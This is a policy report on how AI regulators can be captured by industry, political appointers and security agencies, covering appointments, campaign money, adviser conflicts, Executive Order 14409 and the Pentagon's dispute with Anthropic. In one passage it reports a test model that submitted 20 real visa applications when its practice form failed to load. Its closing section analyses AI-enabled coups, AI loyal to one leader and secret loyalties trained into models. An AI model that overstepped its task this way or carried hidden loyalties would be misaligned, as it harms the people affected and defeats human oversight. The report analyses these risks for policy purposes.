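A company can influence an appointment without asking for anything if most of the qualified people have worked for it or similar firms. It can strengthen this effect by encouraging certain employees to apply, or by letting them keep shares they would normally lose when they leave, as some Wall Street banks have done for staff who join the government.

In September 2025, the Irish government named Niamh Sweeney, a former Facebook lobbyist, as one of the three members of its Data Protection Commission. She had been Facebook's head of public policy in Ireland and later held a senior policy job at WhatsApp. Meta, which owns both, has its European headquarters in Ireland, as do Google, X and OpenAI. The commission therefore takes the lead in enforcing EU privacy law against these companies, including when they train AI models on personal data.

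There is no public evidence that Meta asked for Sweeney's appointment. The state's recruitment service ran a competition, and the government made the final decision. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission, and critics objected that a lawyer whose firm had worked for large technology companies sat on the selection panel. Defenders pointed to the open competition and to Sweeney's wider experience, which included journalism and advising a deputy prime minister.

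In February 2026, a few months after Sweeney started, the commission opened an inquiry into sexualised images that people had made with X's AI model, Grok. That shows it was still willing to investigate AI companies, but not how it would treat Meta, which competes with X. She also has only one vote in three, and other European regulators can overrule the Irish commission. In 2023, it proposed not to fine Meta over data transfers to the United States, but the other regulators made it impose a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

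### Campaign money

Election spending affects regulators indirectly by helping to decide who becomes president or senator. In the United States, companies and individuals can give unlimited sums to super PACs, which are committees that campaign for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them.

Two networks of super PACs with money from the AI industry took opposite sides in the 2026 midterm elections.

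| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and a single national rulebook | Stricter safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

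The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Together the networks spent at least $117 million, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Public First reported its own figure, and Leading the Future's may include spending on other races, such as the $2 million it spent supporting Florida's next governor.

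Anthropic's share is also hard to determine. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the Public First network, came from Anthropic. But Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic donated to a nonprofit in the network and barred it from spending the money on elections.

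The industry's owners also gave money outside these networks. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Elon Musk, whose businesses include the AI developer xAI, spent more than $445 million. A donor like Musk has many interests besides AI, so not all of this should be counted as spending on AI policy.

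The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's spending may have helped keep out one critic of the industry, but it didn't replace him with an ally. It may still deter other legislators from regulating AI, since they now know they could face similar spending in their next primary.

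The attack also caused trouble for the people who funded it. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Its affiliates' largest spend on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. The Florida candidate it supported won, then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

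Donors' money also has limited influence over appointments, because the president wasn't on the ballot in 2026 and some posts, including CAISSI's director, need no Senate vote. But for posts that do need one, a single friendly committee chair can be enough to stop a nominee whom a donor dislikes.

### Advisers who own part of the industry

When a post needs no Senate vote, the president's advisers may have more influence than any senator over who fills it. David Sacks became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 while remaining a partner at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures.

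Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless the government waives the rule. In March 2025 the White House gave Sacks a waiver for cryptocurrency, which Senator Elizabeth Warren examined in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own. The White House acknowledged that his work could affect the value of his remaining holdings, but decided that they were too small a share of his investment assets, at less than 3.8 per cent, to influence him.

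For someone with $500 million invested, 3.8 per cent is still $19 million. When Warren wrote her letter, the public couldn't check the figures because Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential.

His AI holdings followed a similar pattern. Axios (2025) reported in June that he was selling his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta. In December he and Craft still held more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The number is a poor measure of how much he stood to gain, because it counts a small stake in a firm that merely uses AI the same as a large stake in a developer.

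Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. But the crypto waiver, as Warren quotes it, let the White House make the final decision about its own adviser's conflicts and only required it to consult the ethics office.

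Sacks could keep his job at Craft because he was a "special government employee", a temporary status limited to 130 days of work in any 365. Senator Warren and seven other members of Congress pointed out in a letter (2025) that someone who had worked every business day since the inauguration would have reached the limit on 25 July 2025. The White House said it counted only the days Sacks did government work. He stayed in the role until March 2026.

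In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, a major victory for Sacks. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the measure. Sacks may have supported it because he thought it was right. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposed Sacks, told NPR that he was more concerned about Sacks's judgement than his conflicts of interest. If Bannon is right, Sacks would have given the same advice even if he had sold all his shares.

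After leaving the role, Sacks became co-chair of the president's science and technology council. The Daily Signal lists Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the council's members. Jay Clayton, who took over as the president's lead official on AI in October, has no background in the technology industry. But Sacks and Huang still advise the president, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Clayton's Super Intelligence Force also includes Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was previously managing partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm.

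Advisers have influence only while the president listens to them, and Sacks had to compete with officials who were more worried about security. It's also easier to trace an adviser's influence on a published order than on an appointment, where the important conversation may be about candidates who are never publicly named.

### Objecting to the head of a body

Companies can also try to get rid of someone they dislike. ExxonMobil did this in 2001, and its request later became public.

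Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist, had chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change since 1996. The panel assesses climate research for governments. On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush became president, the ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol faxed the White House's environmental council a memo asking, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?"

Randol's requests were not limited to Watson. Climate Files' *2001 ExxonMobil’s Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team* shows that he also asked whether three Clinton-era officials had been removed from their positions of influence. He recommended two critics of mainstream climate science, Richard Lindzen and John Christy, for posts managing American participation in the panel. NRDC obtained the memo through a freedom of information request and released it in April 2002 with *Confidential Papers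 Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002).

The United States couldn't dismiss Watson, but his term was ending and it could decline to renominate him. Revkin (2002), in *Dispute Arises Over a Push to Change Climate Panel*, reported on 2 April that the State Department had decided against renominating him and was leaning towards Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Energy and car industry lobbyists were due to meet senior officials that afternoon to argue for Pachauri. The meeting was too late to explain the decision against Watson, but Revkin also described a year of earlier lobbying. White House officials said Randol's letter had no bearing on the decision.

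The panel's member governments elected Pachauri by 76 votes to 49 in Geneva on 19 April, three days before another conference dismissed José Bustani. The Ecologist's *How ExxonMobil had an IPCC chairman fired* notes that Britain voted for Watson. American opposition clearly hurt him, but developing countries had their own reason to support an Indian candidate, because they wanted a stronger role in the panel's work.

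Pachauri's defenders could point out that he was highly regarded and already one of the panel's vice-chairs. Ralph Cicerone, a leading atmospheric scientist, had warned the State Department that choosing someone from outside the field would greatly reduce the emphasis on science. The panel's next major report doesn't support that prediction. In 2001, under Watson, the panel had judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In the 2007 report, under Pachauri, it raised this to "very likely", meaning a probability of more than 90 per cent.

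The memo is unusually good evidence that a company wanted to replace the head of a scientific body. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, it isn't evidence of capture, because the panel's findings didn't shift in the industry's favour. Hundreds of scientists write the panel's reports, so the chair has limited control over them. The director of a small AI testing institute can withhold a report without anyone else's agreement, so a company that got the director replaced might gain more influence over what the institute publishes.

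Britain replaced the chair of its competition authority in January 2025, and no such memo has come to light. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block mergers and set rules for the largest technology companies. Companies had complained about the CMA for years. When it blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the decision was bad for Britain. The authority later approved a revised deal.

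The government had asked regulators for ideas to increase economic growth. On 21 January it announced that the authority's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, was stepping down less than halfway through a five-year term. It named Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business until 2020, as interim chair. The government made the decision, and nothing in its announcement suggests that Amazon asked for either change.

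Ministers defended the change openly. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said he wanted regulators to make pro-business decisions. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's strategy. Gurr's supporters could also point to his experience of running large organisations, including the Natural History Museum. Critics thought the government had told the authority to go easy on companies like his former employer.

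The authority's record after the change is mixed. Two days after the announcement, it opened investigations into Apple's and Google's control of mobile phone software, and in October 2025 it gave both companies a legal status that allows it to regulate their conduct. In March 2025 it ended its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because it decided that it had no power to investigate the partnership as a merger. Staff had started some of this work under Bokkerink, so the record is weak evidence about Gurr's effect on the authority.

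An independent inquiry group at the authority also recommended in July 2025 that the authority consider similar investigations of Amazon and Microsoft over cloud computing, which AI developers depend on. The chair doesn't control these groups, but the authority decides whether to follow their advice. The government had also given the authority new formal guidance to support growth. If the authority became more lenient, it would be hard to separate Gurr's effect from that of the guidance. The government's aims were public, so this was clearly political control, though it may have served the industry too.

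Objections to an official can come from outside the industry they oversee, including from the government itself. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, while it was in a dispute with Anthropic, so a competitor that wanted him gone would have needed to do little.

### The prospect of a later job

The hope of an industry job can affect both regulators and the ministers who appoint them. Rishi Sunak set up Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister in 2023, and two years later became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move shows that the official favoured these companies while in government.

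Companies can't rely on the prospect of a job to influence regulators, since the evidence is mixed on whether American regulators go easy on future employers. A company may also have no job to offer when an official leaves, and the official can't sue if it breaks an informal promise. But a company that regularly hires former regulators doesn't need to promise anything, because officials can see that it hired their predecessors.

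### When developers want different regulators

Rivalry among developers makes it harder for the industry as a whole to capture a regulator. In the Bores race, a network supported by Anthropic spent almost twice as much defending him as a network funded by OpenAI's president and others spent attacking him. Competitors also have a reason to expose each other's lobbying, and they know enough to spot a rule written to benefit one company.

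Rivalry between developers can make capturing a regulator more attractive to a single firm. Suppose a candidate to head a regulator would be worth $30 million to developer A and would cost developers B and C $20 million each. The industry would lose $10 million overall, so a trade association wouldn't support the candidate. A would still spend up to $30 million to get the candidate appointed. B and C could spend up to $40 million between them to block the appointment, but each would prefer the other to pay, and neither would spend more than $20 million alone.

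Capture by a single developer may be difficult to recognise. A regulator that favours one company could still be strict with others, so its record would include plenty of investigations and fines. To detect the favouritism, outsiders would have to compare how the regulator treated similar conduct by different companies, not just count its cases.

Rival developers can also want the same policy. OpenAI and Google compete to sell AI models, but both lobbied for the federal measure against state AI laws. Although Leading the Future and Public First disagree about regulation, NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI funded largely by technology money. If an appointing authority hears only from these two camps, it may consider only candidates acceptable to one developer or another, and never someone who wants to stop a dangerous project.

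### Whether to exclude people from industry

The simplest response would be to bar anyone who has worked for a developer from overseeing AI. The usual objection is that regulators would then struggle to judge the technology. Someone who has trained a large model may know which tests a company could easily pass without making the model safer, and which claims about cost or delay are excuses. Without such people, a regulator might become dependent on the company in a different way, by having to accept its explanations.

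Regulators who come from industry can also be strict. Tom Wheeler had led the lobbying groups for both the American cable and mobile phone industries before he became chair of the Federal Communications Commission in 2013. Two years later the commission adopted strong rules on how internet providers treat traffic, and both industries' groups sued to block the rules. One example doesn't show how often this happens.

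The argument from expertise is strongest for the people who design and run tests. It's weaker for a former lobbyist or executive, whose experience may be in dealing with governments or running a business. The head of an oversight body doesn't need to know everything the staff know, so a government could hire former developers as testers and choose a head from elsewhere. That person would still need to know enough to tell when the testers were wrong.

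Governments that do appoint people from industry can try to limit the conflict in several ways.

| Measure | What it deals with | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal from cases about a former employer | Direct decisions about that company | Decisions about its competitors, and general rules | The body loses its head's judgement in those cases |
| Divestment | Gains from a company's success | Friendships, shared views and hopes of returning | People with large or hard-to-sell holdings may refuse the job |
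| A waiting period before appointment | Recent ties | Older loyalties | Technical knowledge goes out of date |
| A waiting period after leaving | Quick rewards for leniency | Jobs that start after the period ends | Fewer people may want the post |

Recusal works best when a regulator deals with many unrelated companies. AI has only a few frontier developers, and decisions about one affect the others. If the chair of the British authority stepped aside from a cloud computing case against Amazon but took part in one against Microsoft, he would still be making decisions about Amazon's main competitor. A general standard for testing models affects every developer, so a former employee of any of them would have to stay out of the institute's most important work.

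Divestment is better suited to general rules, because an official with no shares gains nothing when the whole industry does well. Outsiders can also check it more easily. But shares in private companies, which include many AI firms, can be hard to sell quickly. American tax law lets most federal officials postpone tax on investments they sell to avoid a conflict, but excludes special government employees like Sacks. Extending that relief to them would make it easier to demand a full sale.

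The effect of a waiting period before appointment depends heavily on its length. Gurr had left Amazon more than four years before his appointment, so a two-year rule wouldn't have excluded him. For a technical post, even two years may be too long, because the candidate would never have worked on the newest models. A waiting period after leaving office lets the regulator appoint someone with current knowledge, while preventing the companies it oversees from hiring that person straight away. But the official gives up income, and if the developers are the only other employers, the government may have to pay officials during the waiting period to attract good candidates.

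## Military and intelligence control of AI oversight

Recusal rules and waiting periods are meant for officials who come from companies. They do not prevent an army or intelligence agency, which is already part of the government, from taking over part of an overseer's work without anyone changing jobs.

Militaries buy and use AI systems, sometimes where a failure would kill their own people, so officers have good reasons to want honest tests of whether the systems work. They have less reason to welcome limits on how they may use them, since a limit such as a ban on mass surveillance restricts what a military can do even if the software never makes a mistake.

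A military can also classify a finding to keep it secret, whereas a company needs the regulator to withhold it. A tester who publishes a classified finding risks prison.

A military can also lend its officers to the body that oversees it. These officers eventually return to the military, which decides their next promotion, so resisting it could hurt their careers even if a civilian appointed them.

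An AI overseer run by military officers may serve the military's interests instead of the public's, even if an elected president has legitimate reasons for wanting officers to handle a dangerous technology. This differs from regulatory capture because no industry has to be involved.

### The fight over atomic energy

The United States argued about military control of atomic energy in 1945, when Congress had to decide who would run the laboratories and factories where the Army had built the atomic bomb. In October, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It proposed nine part-time commissioners and a full-time administrator, and serving officers could hold any of these posts. The administrator would have had most of the day-to-day power, and many scientists expected the job to go to a general.

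May's committee held one day of hearings and added a second only after protests. Scientists who had worked on the bomb organised against the bill, objecting to the military's role and to the harsh penalties for breaching security. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that called for five full-time commissioners. By early 1946 President Truman wanted all five to be civilians.

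Then news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and support for a military role revived. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with a broad right to review the commission's work. After a public outcry he accepted a narrower version.

Under the Atomic Energy Act that Truman signed in August 1946, the president appointed five civilian commissioners with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The secretaries of war and the navy chose the members of a Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to consult on any matter the committee considered related to military uses of atomic energy. If the committee objected to something, either secretary could take the dispute to the president. The head of the commission's weapons division had to be a member of the armed forces.

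The military therefore couldn't choose the commissioners, but it could watch their work and appeal their decisions to a higher authority. It also later gained custody of nuclear weapons without any change in who appointed the commissioners. The commission at first kept the finished bombs, and in 1948 Truman refused to hand them to the armed forces. During the Korean War he let the Air Force have nine, and by the late 1960s the military held nearly all of them. The 1946 act had always allowed the president to order such transfers, so the military didn't need to capture the commission to get the weapons.

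The commission's other problem was that it had to both promote and regulate atomic energy. It tested bombs in Nevada and also told people living downwind whether the fallout was dangerous. A 1954 law let companies build reactors under licences from the commission, which was supposed to encourage them to do so. Two years later, the commission's safety advisers doubted that a reactor planned near Detroit could run without endangering the public. The commission kept their report from the public and allowed construction to begin. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

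In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving the safety of civilian reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research, promotion and the weapons programme to a separate agency. This ended the conflict of interest over power stations but left the weapons plants without an outside safety regulator. In 1988, after revelations of contamination at those plants, Congress created a board to review them. The board can make recommendations but can't enforce them.

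### How far the comparison goes

| | Atomic energy in 1946 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Contractors working for the government | Private companies, mostly for commercial customers |
| Who owns it | The government | The companies |
| What the government can keep secret | Nearly all technical knowledge of the subject | Its own findings, but not most of what companies and universities know |
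| The military's position | Only customer for the main product | One large customer among many |
| Who both promotes and checks it | The Atomic Energy Commission | CAISSI, and more recently a White House task force |

Private ownership makes it harder for a military to control knowledge about AI. Once a company releases a model, universities and foreign institutes can test it and publish their results without the US military's permission, whereas nobody outside the government could do this with a nuclear bomb.

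But private ownership also makes the government depend on companies' cooperation. Agencies with large contracts and secret intelligence about hackers have the most to offer in return, and a small civilian testing centre can't match either.

The 1974 split also suggests that a civilian AI regulator covering only commercial models may be independent and still have no authority over the military versions.

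### Executive Order 14409

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, during the dispute over CAISSI's publications, made security agencies central to testing AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

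The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the Pentagon, and a serving general or admiral has traditionally run it. The order lists the officials the director should consult about the decision, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The list includes nobody from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, although the agencies must consult the department about the process as a whole.

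The NSA director's decision can't stop a company from releasing a model, because developers choose whether to take part and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. Developers who take part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

The NSA director has influence over who gets to see a model early, because the government helps developers select the trusted partners. He may also influence who sees the assessments, which agencies are to share with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Office of Senator Budd read the order as leaving that judgement to the director, but the wording is ambiguous and could mean that the director decides only which models are covered.

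The post of NSA director could easily become an appointment chokepoint. In April 2025 Trump fired the director, General Timothy Haugh, without publicly giving a reason, and an acting director then ran the agency for months. A permanent director needs Senate confirmation but has no protection from dismissal.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to several gaps in the order, which doesn't define a covered model and relies on money agencies already have. Major developers might decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find a problem. A collection of sensitive details about the best models would also attract spies. The benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was bad at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it.

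Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies are to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA therefore has to judge how dangerous the models are while it and other national security agencies are under instructions to adopt them. The Atomic Energy Commission had much the same conflict. But the memorandum also requires the systems to be reliable and controllable.

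In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) thinks few people would object to better cyber defence on its own, but criticises what the order leaves out. It may be reasonable to classify instructions for breaking into a power grid, but it's harder to see why the public shouldn't know how many models the government tested or how many failed.

### The Super Intelligence Force

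The task force Trump created in October has a much wider remit. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering, is one of three vice chairs. The other two, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, are from civilian agencies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a member and David Sacks as an outside participant. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

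Clayton's title is a poor guide to what he will do. He spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term. He has cited the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. A career intelligence officer in the same job might have looked to other institutions.

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days to report, which would make the deadline 12 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times, the charter covers civil liberties, the possible effects of too much regulation, cybersecurity and other risks. The task force also asked the president's council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability". Sacks and several technology executives sit on that council, so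 industry can influence the task force even though a security official runs it.

The Pentagon's clearest gain so far is control over how companies report accidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load it found the real one (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and at their first meeting they assigned Michael to design a reporting system for developers. According to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), the system should warn the government early about breaches, hacks and attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

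Whoever designs such a reporting system decides which incidents count and which agencies see the reports. If the reports go only to the Pentagon, CAISSI might not learn about a failure that its tests should have caught. These choices would matter more if reporting became a legal duty, a possibility the charter reportedly raises. But companies would also report to others. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a wave of state laws that require developers to report critical incidents.

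Civilians still have a role in this work alongside the security agencies. The day after the task force's first meeting, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents do something nobody told them to do. The practices include notifying the government and sharing information with the public. CAISSI could evidently still publish guidance, even though its reports on particular models had stopped.

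By November Michael was speaking publicly for the task force, which he said would soon publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers. He warned that without a framework people trust, "535 legislators" might write something "that could kill the industry" (Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). A senior defence official was also arguing against strict legislation, a position closer to what an industry would want than to any obvious military need. He may simply have thought this was the right policy, and the Pentagon does depend on these companies.

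At a meeting on 12 November, Michael reported progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and others to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force has encouraged regulators not to punish companies when AI overwhelms defences that were reasonable until recently. Such leniency could lead to more honest reporting. The task force's encouragement also shows that a body without a statutory basis can try to influence how regulators use their legal powers.

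The Justice Department has set up an AI unit as its main contact with the task force. When the unit asks, prosecutors should notify it as they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The arrangement gives neither Clayton nor Michael a veto, but it would give a White House that wanted to protect or go after a company a convenient way to learn of a case early.

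### Checks inside the Pentagon

Civilian testers rarely examine the military's AI systems, so offices inside the Pentagon do most of the checking. In 1983 Congress created a director of operational test and evaluation because it didn't trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The Senate must confirm the director, who reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. A major weapon can't normally go into full production until the director has reported on how it performs in realistic conditions.

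In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said much of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of new equipment. The office kept its legal duties, but half the staff can't examine as many programmes as closely. AI makes the shortage worse, because a developer may update the software every few weeks, and test results for one version may not apply to the next. The cuts affected testing of all kinds of weapons, so they aren't evidence of an attempt to weaken AI testing in particular.

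The Pentagon also has an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct. Trump dismissed the incumbent, Robert Storch, in January 2025 along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. A judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials, partly because Trump could have given the notice and dismissed them again.

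In the December after Storch's removal, the office's acting head published a report criticising Hegseth for sending sensitive details of a military operation over Signal, a commercial messaging app. The report is evidence that an acting inspector general won't always obey. But whoever leads the office, the defense secretary can stop an investigation that involves intelligence or operational plans if he decides that national security requires it. He must tell Congress when he does. An investigation of AI on the battlefield could easily involve either.

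U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* required the Pentagon to set up another internal body, a steering committee on advanced AI, by April 2026. Its members include the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. They are well placed to notice when a system doesn't suit their forces, but they all belong to the organisation that wants to use it.

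### The Pentagon and Anthropic

When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. The designation went beyond what a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally do, which is buy from another supplier. It allowed the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's Claude models and bar defense contractors from using them in their work for the department.

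Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising the government. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought its conduct was what mattered.

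The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The Pentagon said the ruling completely validated its position, while Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon has a reasonable practical concern that an army can't plan around software its maker might alter or withdraw during a war. Axios' *AI+ Government* summarises Anthropic's response, which is that it can't control its models once they are running on classified systems. If that's right, the Pentagon had less reason to fear a sudden withdrawal, though a later version of the model could still refuse more tasks.

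The dispute matters to oversight because Emil Michael, who was involved in it, later took charge of the system through which Anthropic and its competitors are to report their accidents. At a hearing in May, five months before he took charge, Henderson referred to a memo by Michael that, in her words, described Anthropic as having a "bad motive". Anthropic might reasonably wonder whether a candid report would be used in the next case against it. Michael has given no sign of wanting to use reports that way, but developers will decide how much to tell him based on what they fear he might do.

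### Whether security agencies should do this work

The strongest argument for giving security agencies a role is that they know things nobody else does. An NSA analyst may know which flaws foreign hackers are looking for and can judge whether a model would help those hackers. Budd, who wanted CAISSI to keep publishing, also praised the NSA's expertise and asked for the two to work together. Some tests can't be public anyway, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system would show others how to do it.

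The history of encryption standards shows both the benefits and the risks of a civilian agency relying on an intelligence agency's expertise. In the 1970s the NSA helped NIST's predecessor set a national standard for encrypting data and had changes made to the design, which outsiders suspected were sabotage. Around 1990 academic researchers discovered a powerful way to attack such ciphers, and the design turned out to resist it already. But the NSA had also favoured a short key, which eventually made the standard easy to break.

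Three decades after that standard, NIST published a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Researchers soon pointed out that whoever chose its constants could have built in a secret way to predict the numbers. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the method the next year. The NSA could influence NIST without changing who ran it, because NIST's staff relied on advice they couldn't fully check. CAISI's staff could end up in the same position if the most important tests of AI models are classified and someone else runs them.

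Security agencies also have a reason to leave some software flaws unfixed, because they can use them for spying. The NSA found a serious weakness in Microsoft Windows and used it for years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tools. Criminals and foreign governments obtained the tools, and in May 2017 an attack based on the same weakness disrupted hospitals across Britain. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps run a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, so the agency will sometimes have to choose between fixing a flaw and using it.

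Both arguments allow for dividing the work. Security agencies could test for hacking and keep the methods secret, while a civilian body saw the results and published what it safely could. That would require civilian staff with clearances and a civilian head whom the security agencies couldn't remove. CAISI has the beginnings of such a staff, since it already writes guidance with the NSA, but its head lacks that protection.

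### If a small group tried to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a handful of people take over a country. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, plotters would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

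Davidson and his colleagues focus on three dangers, and captured oversight plays a different part in each.

| Danger | How it would work | Where a captured overseer would matter |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is loyal to one leader | A president or commander gives the military AI systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal | The leader needs one if a test office must approve the systems, but not if nobody has that job |
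| Secret loyalties | Someone trains a hidden allegiance into a model, and later models may inherit it | Only if testers are good enough to find the allegiance |
| Exclusive access | A few people in a company or government use much more capable AI than anyone else has | It helps them to hide what they have, but they may have no duty to report it anyway |

The argument therefore depends less on capture than it might seem to, because capture becomes important only once a country has built checks that work. The plotters gain nothing by choosing the overseer's head if no overseer has the right to inspect military AI, or if honest testers can't detect a hidden loyalty.

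The power to appoint the heads of oversight bodies is especially important if one person holds it for several of them. As an invented example, suppose a plot has to get past a developer's own staff, a civilian testing centre and the military's test office, and each has an even chance of noticing it and raising the alarm. If they act independently, the plot gets past all three one time in eight. Now suppose a president who is part of the plot has picked the heads of both government bodies, and neither will raise the alarm. Only the developer's staff could then stop the plot, so its chances rise to one in two. If the developer's chief executive is also involved, none of the three checks remains.

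This is still a forecast. It requires AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, and it assumes that plotters could rely on AI more than on people. An AI system that followed the law and refused to help with a coup, which Davidson and his colleagues would consider safe, would be another obstacle. They recommend building systems that way, checking them for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the most powerful ones among several institutions. Under Executive Order 14409, a participating developer can no longer keep its best model entirely to itself, but the first outsiders to see it belong to a small group of security agencies.

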